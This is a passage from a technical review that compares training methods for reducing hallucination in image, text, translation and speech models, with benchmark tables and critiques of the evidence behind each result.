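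HALVA models show no significant drop on any general test at any size. This is good evidence that HALVA preserves performance on VQAv2, where all three models match their base models' scores to one decimal place. The evidence is weak for LLaVA-Bench, which has only 60 questions, so a drop would have to exceed about 10 points to be significant.

The MME row overlaps with the hallucination results, because the 2,000-point total includes the 800 points of MME-Hall. HALVA gained 16.3 points on MME and 16.7 on MME-Hall, so its score on the other six subtasks hardly changed. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA gained 13.9 points overall and 31.7 on MME-Hall, so it lost about 18 on the other six. HA-DPO gained about 22 points on those six subtasks, so its lower MME total comes entirely from MME-Hall. EOS lost about 45 points on the same six and is the only one of these methods for which MME gives clear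 evidence of wider damage.

Sarkar and colleagues also checked whether DPA had harmed the smallest model's writing. On a scale of 0 to 10, GPT-4o-mini rated 100 descriptions from before and after training. Detail fell from 8.37 to 8.35 and fluency from 9.64 to 9.51, but both changes were well within the spread of the ratings.

### A similar gain without hallucinated pairs

Shen and colleagues' own method also reduces hallucinations in LLaVA-1.5, but it uses no hallucinated wording. It trains on ordinary descriptions and gives some tokens more weight than others, depending on how much each one relies on the image. To measure this, they give the model the image and then a copy buried in random noise, and compare the probabilities of each token in the training text:

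d = (p_clean − p_noisy) / max(p_clean, p_noisy)

A colour word whose probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2 when the image becomes noisy has a d of 0.75, so it is image-positive. A word whose probability rises from 0.3 to 0.6 has a d of −0.5, so it is image-negative. Tokens with a d between −0.25 and 0.25 are image-invariant. For example, in the name of a Nintendo Wii console, the first token depended on the image, but most of the later tokens could be predicted from the preceding text.

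The version that reduces hallucination gives extra weight to image-negative tokens. Shen and colleagues reason that hallucinated objects mostly appear among the other two kinds of token, so the model should learn less from those. They report that about 95% of hallucinations lie within three tokens of an image-invariant token. This is weak support, because most tokens are image-invariant, so almost any word would have one nearby. The change in weights is mild, since at the usual setting no token gets more than about 1.65 times the weight of another in the same response.

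Even so, the results for finished LLaVA-1.5 models are close to HALVA's or better. One more pass of training with this weighting lowered sentence-level CHAIR by 9.0 points for the 7-billion-parameter model (from 51.4 to 42.4) and by 6.0 points for the 13-billion-parameter one (from 48.4 to 42.4). It also lowered the share of true objects mentioned by 2.2 points in the smaller model and 0.9 in the larger. HALVA lowered CHAIR by 8.6 and 1.8 points, and ordinary cross-entropy on the same data as the weighting lowered it only to 48.8 and 48.2. The evaluations of HALVA and the weighting were separate, so small differences between their results mean little, but a loss that compares correct and hallucinated words isn't necessary to lower CHAIR by about nine points.

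The results also give reasons to doubt how much the weighting itself achieves. Besides CHAIR, Shen and colleagues used FaithScore, which checks each statement in a description against the image and so covers more than objects. In their five experiments that trained models from an earlier stage, CHAIR fell by 3 to 8 points, while FaithScore changed by one point or less. FaithScore fell in three of the five. They also say that giving extra weight to image-positive tokens increases hallucination, but sentence-level CHAIR rose in only two of the five experiments.

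Another test by Shen and colleagues suggests how noisy these comparisons can be. Ordinary fine-tuning on 150,000 examples gave a sentence-level CHAIR of 57.0. Randomly removing 10% of the data lowered it to 52.8, and removing 20% lowered it to 50.4. Training on all the data with the weighted loss gave 48.8. They ran each experiment once, so the random removals may have helped by chance, or training on slightly less data may reduce hallucination. Either way, a change of several CHAIR points after a single training run isn't strong evidence for any particular loss, including HALVA's.

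### Later scores for HALVA and results on newer models

Nam and Jeong include both LLaVA-based HALVA models in their comparison. Their figures differ slightly from those in the DPA paper, which suggests that they ran a separate evaluation, though they have a competing method. They report that the smaller model's AMBER hallucination rate fell by 3.5 points, close to the 4.2 points reported in the DPA paper. The larger model's rate rose slightly, from 28.1% to 28.8%. Sarkar and colleagues also found that DPA barely changed how often the larger model's descriptions contained an error.

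Results are less consistent on Object HalBench, another test of whether descriptions mention absent objects. The share of descriptions with an error falls from 51.3% to 41.3% for the smaller model but rises from 44.6% to 47.3% for the larger. However, the share of object mentions that are wrong falls from 22.1% to 12.8% for the larger model. Its faulty descriptions may each contain fewer errors, or the figures may come from evaluations with different settings.

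The comparison supports the claim that DPA preserves general ability. On three tests of visual understanding (MMStar, MMVP and CV-Bench), both HALVA models stay within 0.7 points of their base models. By contrast, RLAIF-V lowers the 7-billion-parameter model's CV-Bench score from 61.9 to 42.4. But a model can hallucinate less than HALVA and still keep its abilities. SENTINEL matches or exceeds the 7-billion-parameter base model on all three tests, and its AMBER hallucination rate is less than half of HALVA's.

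Nam and Jeong's results suggest that gains on LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, overstate what to expect from newer models. The table compares five of the models they trained with ViPSy, their method based on generated images. The hallucination column averages five error measures from AMBER and Object HalBench, and the other column averages the three tests of visual understanding.

| Base model | Hallucination average (lower is better) | General average (higher) |
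|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 25.2 → 3.7 | 39.5 → 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 9.5 → 8.2 | 64.9 → 66.1 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 7B | 6.7 → 5.8 | 48.9 → 50.1 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 8.7 → 6.8 | 69.1 → 69.8 |
| Kimi-VL A3B | 11.5 → 8.7 | 58.0 → 59.5 |

The error average falls by 85% for LLaVA-1.5 but only 12% to 25% for the newer models. After training, LLaVA-1.5 has both the lowest error average and the lowest general average of the five. A model can evidently become very good at not naming absent objects while remaining weak at understanding images. The trained LLaVA-1.5 may also name fewer objects, but there are no coverage figures to check this.

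Most of ViPSy's effect on LLaVA-1.5 doesn't depend on the generated images. Pairs chosen from the model's own descriptions, without the visual cue, lowered the error average from 25.2 to 7.1. Adding a cue from simple changes to the original image, such as cropping, lowered it to 4.8, and a cue from generated images lowered it to 3.7. The choice of model to write the descriptions mattered more than the cue. With the same method for making cues, descriptions by larger models gave averages between 11.2 and 16.0. HALVA's pairs have the same disadvantage because Gemini wrote them.

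Unlike DPA, ViPSy also trains the image encoder. Nam and Jeong tested the encoder separately by fitting a simple classifier to its output. With eight labelled examples of each category from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, accuracy rose from 59.3% to 60.0%. Because the test didn't involve the language model, this small gain can't come from that model becoming more cautious.

### DreamRealm and its edited images

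A model can lower DPA's loss just by learning which words Gemini tends to plant. The edited images in DreamRealm, the method of Cui and colleagues, make that shortcut less useful. Take the spatula that lies to the left of the pizza in the original picture and to the right in the edited one. A model might give the two possible answers these probabilities:

| | "left" | "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.30 | 0.60 |
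| Edited image | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The first part of the loss compares the answers within each row. For the original image it is log(1 + 0.60/0.30), or 1.099, which equals the pairwise loss. For the edited image it is log(1 + 0.10/0.80), or 0.118. The second part compares the images within each column. It is log(1 + 0.10/0.30), or 0.288, for "left" and log(1 + 0.60/0.80), or 0.560, for "right". The third part is ordinary cross-entropy on the correct answer for each image, which averages 0.714. Cui and colleagues average each part, weight the first two by 0.5 and add all three, which gives 1.230 here.

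A model that ignored the image would give each answer the same probability in both rows. Its column loss would be log 2, or 0.693, whatever those probabilities were, so the model can lower that loss only by using the image. The cross-entropy term also directly raises the correct answer's probability, which should limit likelihood displacement. For answers of several tokens, the loss uses the average log-probability per token, whereas DPA uses the sum. The loss has no reference model or KL term. If a question has several wrong answers, the comparisons cover all of them. The loss omits the column part when a question has no usable edited image.

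Making the images takes the most resources. From 48,012 questions about images, Cui and colleagues selected 114,982 wrong answers that Qwen3.5-9B, the model they planned to train, was likely to give. An image generator produced edited pictures for 91,986 of these answers. A separate model then checked the pictures, in most cases by answering the question without seeing the intended answer, and human reviewers judged those that passed. This left 28,960 pictures, about half of them for simple counting questions.

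Cui and colleagues also trained the same model with other losses on the same data, and with their own loss on the original images alone. In the table, a pair of MMVP questions counts as correct only if the model gets both right. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning.

| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | HallusionBench accuracy | MMVP pairs | AMBER accuracy | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate (lower is better) | CV-Bench, 2D part | Descriptions with an absent object (lower) |
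|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 63.3 | 88.3 | 47.9 | 82.2 | 30.3 |
| DreamRealm's loss, original images only | 61.8 | 62.7 | 87.2 | 35.4 | 79.6 | 11.0 |
| Cross-entropy | 73.2 | 68.7 | 92.1 | 35.4 | 82.9 | 12.3 |
| DPO | 67.7 | 74.0 | 89.5 | 34.4 | 78.8 | 11.3 |
| GRPO | 74.3 | 70.0 | 90.7 | 30.2 | 82.2 | 15.7 |
| DreamRealm | 78.2 | 74.7 | 91.0 | 27.1 | 82.9 | 8.7 |

The experiment in the second row is the closest of these to applying DPA to a recent model. With only the original images, DreamRealm's loss reduces to cross-entropy plus a comparison of the correct answer with wrong ones. Free descriptions improved greatly, but HallusionBench accuracy fell by nine points. HALVA showed the opposite pattern, with larger gains on questions than in descriptions. DreamRealm's loss covers whole short answers rather than phrases and has no KL term, so the result can't be used to predict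 how DPA would affect Qwen3.5. But it suggests that comparing correct and wrong answers for a fixed image can make a strong model worse at answering questions about images.

With the edited images included, training with plain cross-entropy improves on the untrained model in every column and gives the best AMBER accuracy. Adding the comparison terms raises scores by five points on HallusionBench and six on MMVP pairs, but by almost nothing on CV-Bench. Their gain on MMHal-Bench amounts to eight of its 96 questions.

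The last column should be interpreted with caution because the trained models may simply write shorter descriptions, as their training data consists of answers to specific questions. Every kind of training cut the share of faulty descriptions by roughly half or more, including the version that worsened the HallusionBench score. Cui and colleagues don't report description length or coverage, so the scores can't rule out this explanation.

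Cui and colleagues also used the Qwen3.5 data to train three other models. HallusionBench accuracy rose by 4.3 points for Qwen2.5-VL, 1.8 for Gemma 4 and 0.7 for InternVL3.5, compared with 7.3 for Qwen3.5 itself. Cui and colleagues attribute Qwen3.5's larger gain to training on its own errors. But on held-out questions from the same source as the training data, Qwen3.5 improved less than two of the other models. It went from 64.8% to 68.3%, while Qwen2.5-VL went from 48.4% to 59.7% and Gemma 4 from 39.5% to 50.5%. These weaker models had more room to improve, but they clearly learned a good deal from another model's mistakes.

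## Measured effects in text and speech models

A description of a photograph can be checked against the photograph, and a translation or summary against its input, but a biography written from memory has no input to check it against. None of the studies in this section uses DPA's loss on altered phrases. Most apply a logistic loss to whole responses, so they test whether training on pairs of correct and hallucinated text helps in tasks without images, but not whether marking the wrong words would help more.

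### Biographies and medical answers

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) trained the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-1 and Llama-2 with whole-response DPO. They sampled ten biographies of each of 296 well-known people and six answers to each of 900 questions about common medical conditions. They scored every response, formed every possible pair of responses to the same prompt, and marked the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred.

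The experiments used two kinds of score. The first, FActScore, is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. The second needs no outside source. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as what instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and Llama-1 answers it 20 times. The model's confidence in a claim is the share of answers that match the most common one, and a response's score is its claims' average confidence.

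The table gives the number of correct and false claims per response about people and conditions outside the training set. The baseline is ordinary fine-tuning on all the sampled responses.

| Model and training | Biographies: correct | Biographies: false | Medical: correct | Medical: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, baseline | 13.8 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 6.3 |
| Llama-1, DPO with FActScore | 14.8 | 3.8 | 10.9 | 4.5 |
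| Llama-1, DPO with confidence | 10.6 | 2.9 | 12.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama-2, baseline | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama-2, DPO with FActScore | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Llama-2, DPO with confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Training on FActScore pairs reduced false claims by 29% to 69% and in no case reduced correct ones, so the models didn't become more accurate just by saying less. With confidence pairs, Llama-1's biographies lost about three quarters of their false claims and a quarter of their correct ones, while its medical answers gained both correct and false claims.

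FActScore both ranked the training pairs and measured the results, which could inflate the gains. Human checkers who compared Llama-1's responses with Wikipedia also found that the share of correct facts rose from 58% to 85% in biographies and from 66% to 84% in medical answers. GPT-4 also judged the FActScore-trained model less conversational than the baseline in 78% of Llama-1 comparisons and 66% of Llama-2 comparisons.

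The gains were smaller for a model that had already gone through preference training. Starting from Llama-2-Chat, DPO with FActScore cut false claims in biographies from 6.4 to 4.1 and raised correct ones from 19.0 to 19.9. In medical answers, false and correct claims both fell by about 0.25.

*FLAME* (2024) built factuality pairs in much the same way, from ten biographies of each person. FactTune, which Gu and colleagues compared with Mask-DPO, applies the method of Tian and colleagues to a newer model, with less convincing results. On the general questions in Gu and colleagues' test, correct facts per answer rose from 6.0 to 7.5, but false ones also rose, from 21.3 to 23.1. Biographies still improved, losing about eight false facts for each correct one.

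The behaviour that preference pairs reward matters more than the use of DPO. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) tested seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and found that standard DPO often made them hallucinate more, with the rate rising from 18.2% to 23.8% for Qwen2-7B and from 9.8% to 14.2% for Gemma-2-2B. The paper attributes this to preferences that reward fluent, confident answers whether or not they are true. Its own loss, F-DPO, adds a factuality-aware margin and lowered the rate from 42.4% to 8.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 29.0% to 15.4% for Llama-3-8B. Qwen3-8B also became slightly less helpful, and the hallucination rate alone can't show whether a model now makes fewer claims.

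### Summaries and descriptions of tables

*SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) trains models to stay faithful to a source, so even a true statement counts as an error if the source doesn't support it. The method first fine-tunes a model on half of a dataset. For the other half, the preferred response is the human-written reference text. The rejected response takes each token from the fine-tuned model with probability 1 − α, or from the original model with probability α. The original model doesn't see the source, so it inserts fluent words that the source doesn't support. The method then trains the fine-tuned model on these pairs with whole-response DPO.

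The table compares this with ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B on the full dataset. The faithfulness scores come from models that judge whether the source supports the generated text. The last column shows word overlap with the reference text, measured by BLEU for WebNLG and ROUGE-L for the summaries.

| Task | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Overlap with reference (higher) |
|---|---|---|
| ToTTo, describing table cells | 46.4 → 51.9 | Not available |
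| WebNLG, describing a set of linked facts | 79.4 → 83.4 | 48.4 → 48.2 |
| XSum, one-sentence news summaries | 56.3 → 65.1 | 34.9 → 27.6 |
| PubMed, conclusions of medical papers | 46.9 → 58.2 | 24.6 → 24.0 |

On ToTTo, a measure of how much of the table's content the model reproduced also rose, from 80.6 to 86.1, so the model didn't gain faithfulness by leaving things out. There is no equivalent check for the summaries. The large drop in overlap on XSum could mean that the model drops unsupported details, as Duong and colleagues suggest, or that it copies more from the article, which would raise its faithfulness score without making it better at summarising.

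Human judges compared 125 descriptions from ToTTo. They found the SCOPE version more faithful in 40% of cases and the ordinary version in 15%, with ties in the rest. The gains also held for most tasks on Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, although Llama-2-13B's score for describing restaurants fell from 93.4 to 91.6.

When α was low, the preferred and rejected texts both lost probability and the model began to repeat itself. When α was high, the rejected texts were so easy to recognise that training changed little. Values between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best, and at 0.5 the reference texts kept their probability. With α near zero, the rejected text comes almost entirely from the model, but nobody has checked that it contains an error, so training often penalises a good description. The case for on-policy pairs therefore also depends on the rejected text containing an error.

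### Translation

Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, use a loss closer to DPA's, because its comparison has no reference model. They used ALMA-7B-R, a translation model built on Llama-2, to translate millions of English news sentences into five languages. An automatic detector flagged translations whose meaning was far from the original. For each of these, they sampled 40 new translations from the same model and kept the one closest in meaning to the source if it passed the detector. This produced about 16,600 pairs.

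Tang and colleagues use contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), which takes the pairwise loss on whole translations, multiplies its margin by a constant, and adds cross-entropy on the correct translation. They also give more weight to pairs with a larger gap in detector scores.

On about 470,000 held-out sentences per language, the average hallucination rate fell from 0.127% to 0.005%. A measure of general translation quality fell from 81.8 to 80.8, but adding the model's earlier preference data to the training mix brought it back to 81.6. The hallucination rate also fell from 0.273% to 0.030% in French, Italian and Spanish, which were not in the new training data.

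They then trained with each half of the loss separately. The table counts hallucinated translations on their development set.

| Target language | Before training | Pairwise term only | Cross-entropy only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 202 | 10 | 216 | 7 |
| German | 47 | 5 | 124 | 1 |
| Icelandic | 384 | 72 | 441 | 37 |
| Russian | 186 | 83,836 | 127 | 2 |
| Chinese | 2,178 | 174 | 931 | 73 |

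The pairwise term accounted for most of the reduction in hallucinations in four languages but failed badly in the fifth, where about 18% of translations were hallucinated. Likelihood displacement, in which training also lowers the probability of the correct text, could explain the failure, but the study doesn't track that probability. Cross-entropy alone made results worse in three languages. Combining the two losses worked better than using either alone in every language, which is strong evidence that a pairwise loss needs something to keep the probability of the correct text from falling.

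Between 58% and 86% of these hallucinations, depending on the language, contained looping text, unlike factual errors such as a wrong colour or date. The method's advantage is smaller for milder errors. With a looser detector threshold, the rate fell by 75%, from 1.067% to 0.271%, compared with 96% at the stricter threshold. The same detector selected the training pairs, although a separate test for repeated phrases confirmed the improvement.

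### PRISM: a penalty without a paired token

Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, do without pairs altogether. They start from ordinary fine-tuning data, in this case answers written by the model DeepSeek-V3, and mark the factual statements in each answer. Every sentence gets a risk, r, between 0 and 1 for how poorly supported it is. If a sentence depends on an earlier one with a higher risk, it takes on that risk. For a factual token with probability p, the loss is roughly

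loss = −log p − λ · r · log(1 − p)

The first part of the loss is cross-entropy, and the second is the unlikelihood loss applied to the word that appears in the training text. The two balance at p = 1/(1 + λr), so with λ = 0.1 and a risk r of 0.5, training would push the probability of that word toward about 95% instead of 100%. The published loss averages the second part over factual tokens only, which makes that part somewhat stronger than in this calculation.

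PRISM has no correct token whose probability it can raise, so the probability removed from the penalised token can go to other wrong words, as in other uses of unlikelihood training.

A further rule applies the penalty only if the token is the model's first choice and would remain so if its probability were multiplied by 1 − r and the other tokens shared the difference. Suppose the token has 80% and the runner-up 10%. At a risk of 0.5, they would move to 40% and 30%, so the penalty applies. At a risk of 0.7, they would move to 24% and 38%, so it doesn't. Xu and colleagues use this rule to avoid pushing the model towards a different sentence. But by their formula, the riskiest words can go unpenalised and be trained with plain cross-entropy.

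The baseline for PRISM is ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The factual average covers a hallucination detector and two sets of short questions. The general average covers broad knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction following.

| Model | Factual average | General average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0 → 74.5 | 75.4 → 77.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.0 → 75.7 | 73.9 → 77.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 → 72.9 | 47.3 → 48.0 |

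The factual gains are small. The tests also give the model reference text, such as five retrieved passages for each short question, so they measure use of evidence more than recall. The gain in general ability for Qwen3-8B comes from one instruction-following test, where ordinary fine-tuning scored 45.7 and PRISM scored 61.9. Two rival methods scored 61.0 on it, so the low baseline score may come from a bad training run.

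Varying λ on Qwen3-4B gave these results:

| λ | Factual average | General average | Broad knowledge (MMLU) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary fine-tuning) | 74.0 | 75.4 | 76.2 | 60.8 |
| 0.01 | 73.7 | 74.2 | 75.1 | 53.4 |
| 0.1 | 74.5 | 77.1 | 76.9 | 63.4 |
| 0.5 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 74.9 | 51.8 |
| 1.0 | 74.1 | 73.9 | 73.1 | 54.5 |

Xu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between factual correction and general ability. Both strong settings do score below ordinary fine-tuning on the general average, but the factual benefit is less clear because the factual average doesn't rise with λ. The ten-point jump in instruction following between 0.01 and 0.1 is also large for such a small change in the penalty, which suggests that variation between runs is about as large as the effects in the table.

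### Speech synthesis

A model that reads text aloud can skip words, repeat them or invent new ones. In *AlignDPO*, Zhou, Turbitt and colleagues (2026) trained a 530-million-parameter speech model on pairs of its own recordings. They generated 20 to 30 versions of each sentence, used speech recognition to separate the accurate ones from the rest, then ranked them by how well they matched the speaker's voice and the timing of the text. This gave 156,000 pairs for DPO over whole recordings.

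A few of the model's attention heads, the parts that determine which input positions it draws on, move steadily through the text as the speech proceeds. AlignDPO adds a second term that rewards this left-to-right movement, but only for the preferred recording in each pair.

The results cover 706 English sentences. A severe hallucination has at least four wrong content words.

| Training | Recordings with a hallucination | Severe hallucinations | Word error rate |
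|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 29.8% | 4.4% | 14.2% |
| DPO | 15.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| DPO with the alignment term | 11.3% | 0.6% | 5.2% |

DPO accounts for 80% of the total fall in hallucinated recordings and the alignment term for the other 20%. The alignment term's added effect is statistically significant (p = 0.026), but for severe errors it is a drop from ten recordings to four. Only about half of the recordings the detector flags contain a hallucination, so the percentages in the first column are too high. Human listeners found errors in 24, 10 and 5 of about 53 recordings from each model, which puts the models in the same order.

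On 500 harder texts, such as tongue twisters and phone numbers, the alignment term lowered the word error rate from 29.7% to 27.0%. That gain disappeared when Zhou and colleagues also applied the term to the rejected recordings. Adding the term to ordinary training without DPO hardly helped, and 28.6% of recordings still contained a hallucination. Zhou and colleagues tested only one model design and one way of encoding sound.

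### Facts the model does not know

In translation and speech, the model has the information it needs to answer correctly, but it may lack it when asked for an obscure painter's birthplace. If training favours "Turin" over "Milan" and the model has never learned about the painter, it can memorise the answer, but it may also learn to name a city whenever someone asks for one. It would then make an unsupported claim about the next unknown painter.

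This objection applies more directly to cross-entropy than to the pairwise loss. Suppose the model gives "Turin" 10%, "Milan" 20% and "unknown" 70%. One step on the logits, with a learning rate of 0.1, gives:

| Training | "Turin" | "Milan" | "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10.0% | 20.0% | 70.0% |
| Cross-entropy on "Turin" | 11.4% | 20.5% | 68.1% |
| Pairwise, "Turin" over "Milan" | 10.8% | 18.8% | 70.4% |
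| Pairwise, "unknown" over "Milan" | 9.9% | 19.3% | 70.8% |

Cross-entropy makes both cities more likely and "unknown" less likely. The pairwise loss doesn't act directly on "unknown", although "unknown" would start to lose probability once "Turin" became more likely than "Milan". Adding cross-entropy to stop likelihood displacement, as CPO does, would bring back the problem of both cities gaining probability while "unknown" loses it.

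Most of the evidence on new facts comes from ordinary fine-tuning. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it had already learned and 8,000 new ones. Accuracy on other facts it had learned before fine-tuning peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the new ones. When they trained it only on facts it had already learned, accuracy finished at 96%. The larger models they tested showed the same pattern.

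To test whether the model had picked up a general habit of answering, even when it hadn't learned the answer, Kaplan and colleagues trained it on the countries of invented places. Some places had names like "Bergadena", made from pieces of real city names, and others had random codes. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points for the city-like names and by no more than 4 for the codes. A general habit of answering should have done similar damage in both cases, so they conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things. But they count only questions that the model used to answer correctly, so their test can't show whether it also guesses more often about things it never learned.

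Their account suggests that a pairwise loss could cause the same interference, though they did not test one. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece raises the probability of "Greece" for cities it represents in a similar way, such as Milan. A pair that prefers "Greece" to "Italy" would also directly lower the probability of "Italy" for those cities.

Kaplan and colleagues greatly reduced the damage by adding a KL term. They first trained the model for one pass on known facts, then penalised its outputs for diverging from that version's while it learned the new facts. Accuracy on the other known facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. Penalising changes to the weights worked much less well. DPA also has a KL term but computes it on separate examples, whereas Kaplan and colleagues compute theirs on the training facts.

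Fine-tuning can also fail to teach new facts in a usable form. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a fine-tuned model got up to 80% of questions right when they resembled its training data, but it recalled nothing about newly introduced entities with uncommon names. *PretrainRL* (2026) proposes applying DPO during pretraining, with the true answer as the preferred response and the model's own wrong answers as the rejected ones.

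One reply to the objection is to train only on facts the model knows. Kaplan and colleagues' result for known facts supports this. So does Gu and colleagues' earlier finding that training on preferred answers written with the help of a reference document left the model less accurate than before. Tian and colleagues' confidence score puts the idea into practice by favouring claims the model makes consistently, though it can't catch an error the model repeats every time.

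Another approach is to train the model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a study in which fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions in the style of the unfamiliar examples in their training data. If the answers in those examples are "I don't know", the model should tend to give that answer too. It may also decline questions it could have answered, so a test needs to count lost correct answers as well as avoided false ones.

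Xu and colleagues compared PRISM with two other methods, SEAL and NOVA. SEAL adds a special token with which the model can reject a training target it has no basis for, and NOVA keeps only training examples that are familiar to the model. Neither uses pairs. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, SEAL changed the factual average by −1.1 points on Qwen3-4B, +2.1 on Qwen3-8B and −0.1 on Llama-3.1-8B. NOVA changed it by +0.3, +1.9 and −4.3 points on the same models, in the same order. These tests give the model the relevant passages, so they are a poor measure of either method's main purpose, which is to stop a model from guessing when it lacks information.
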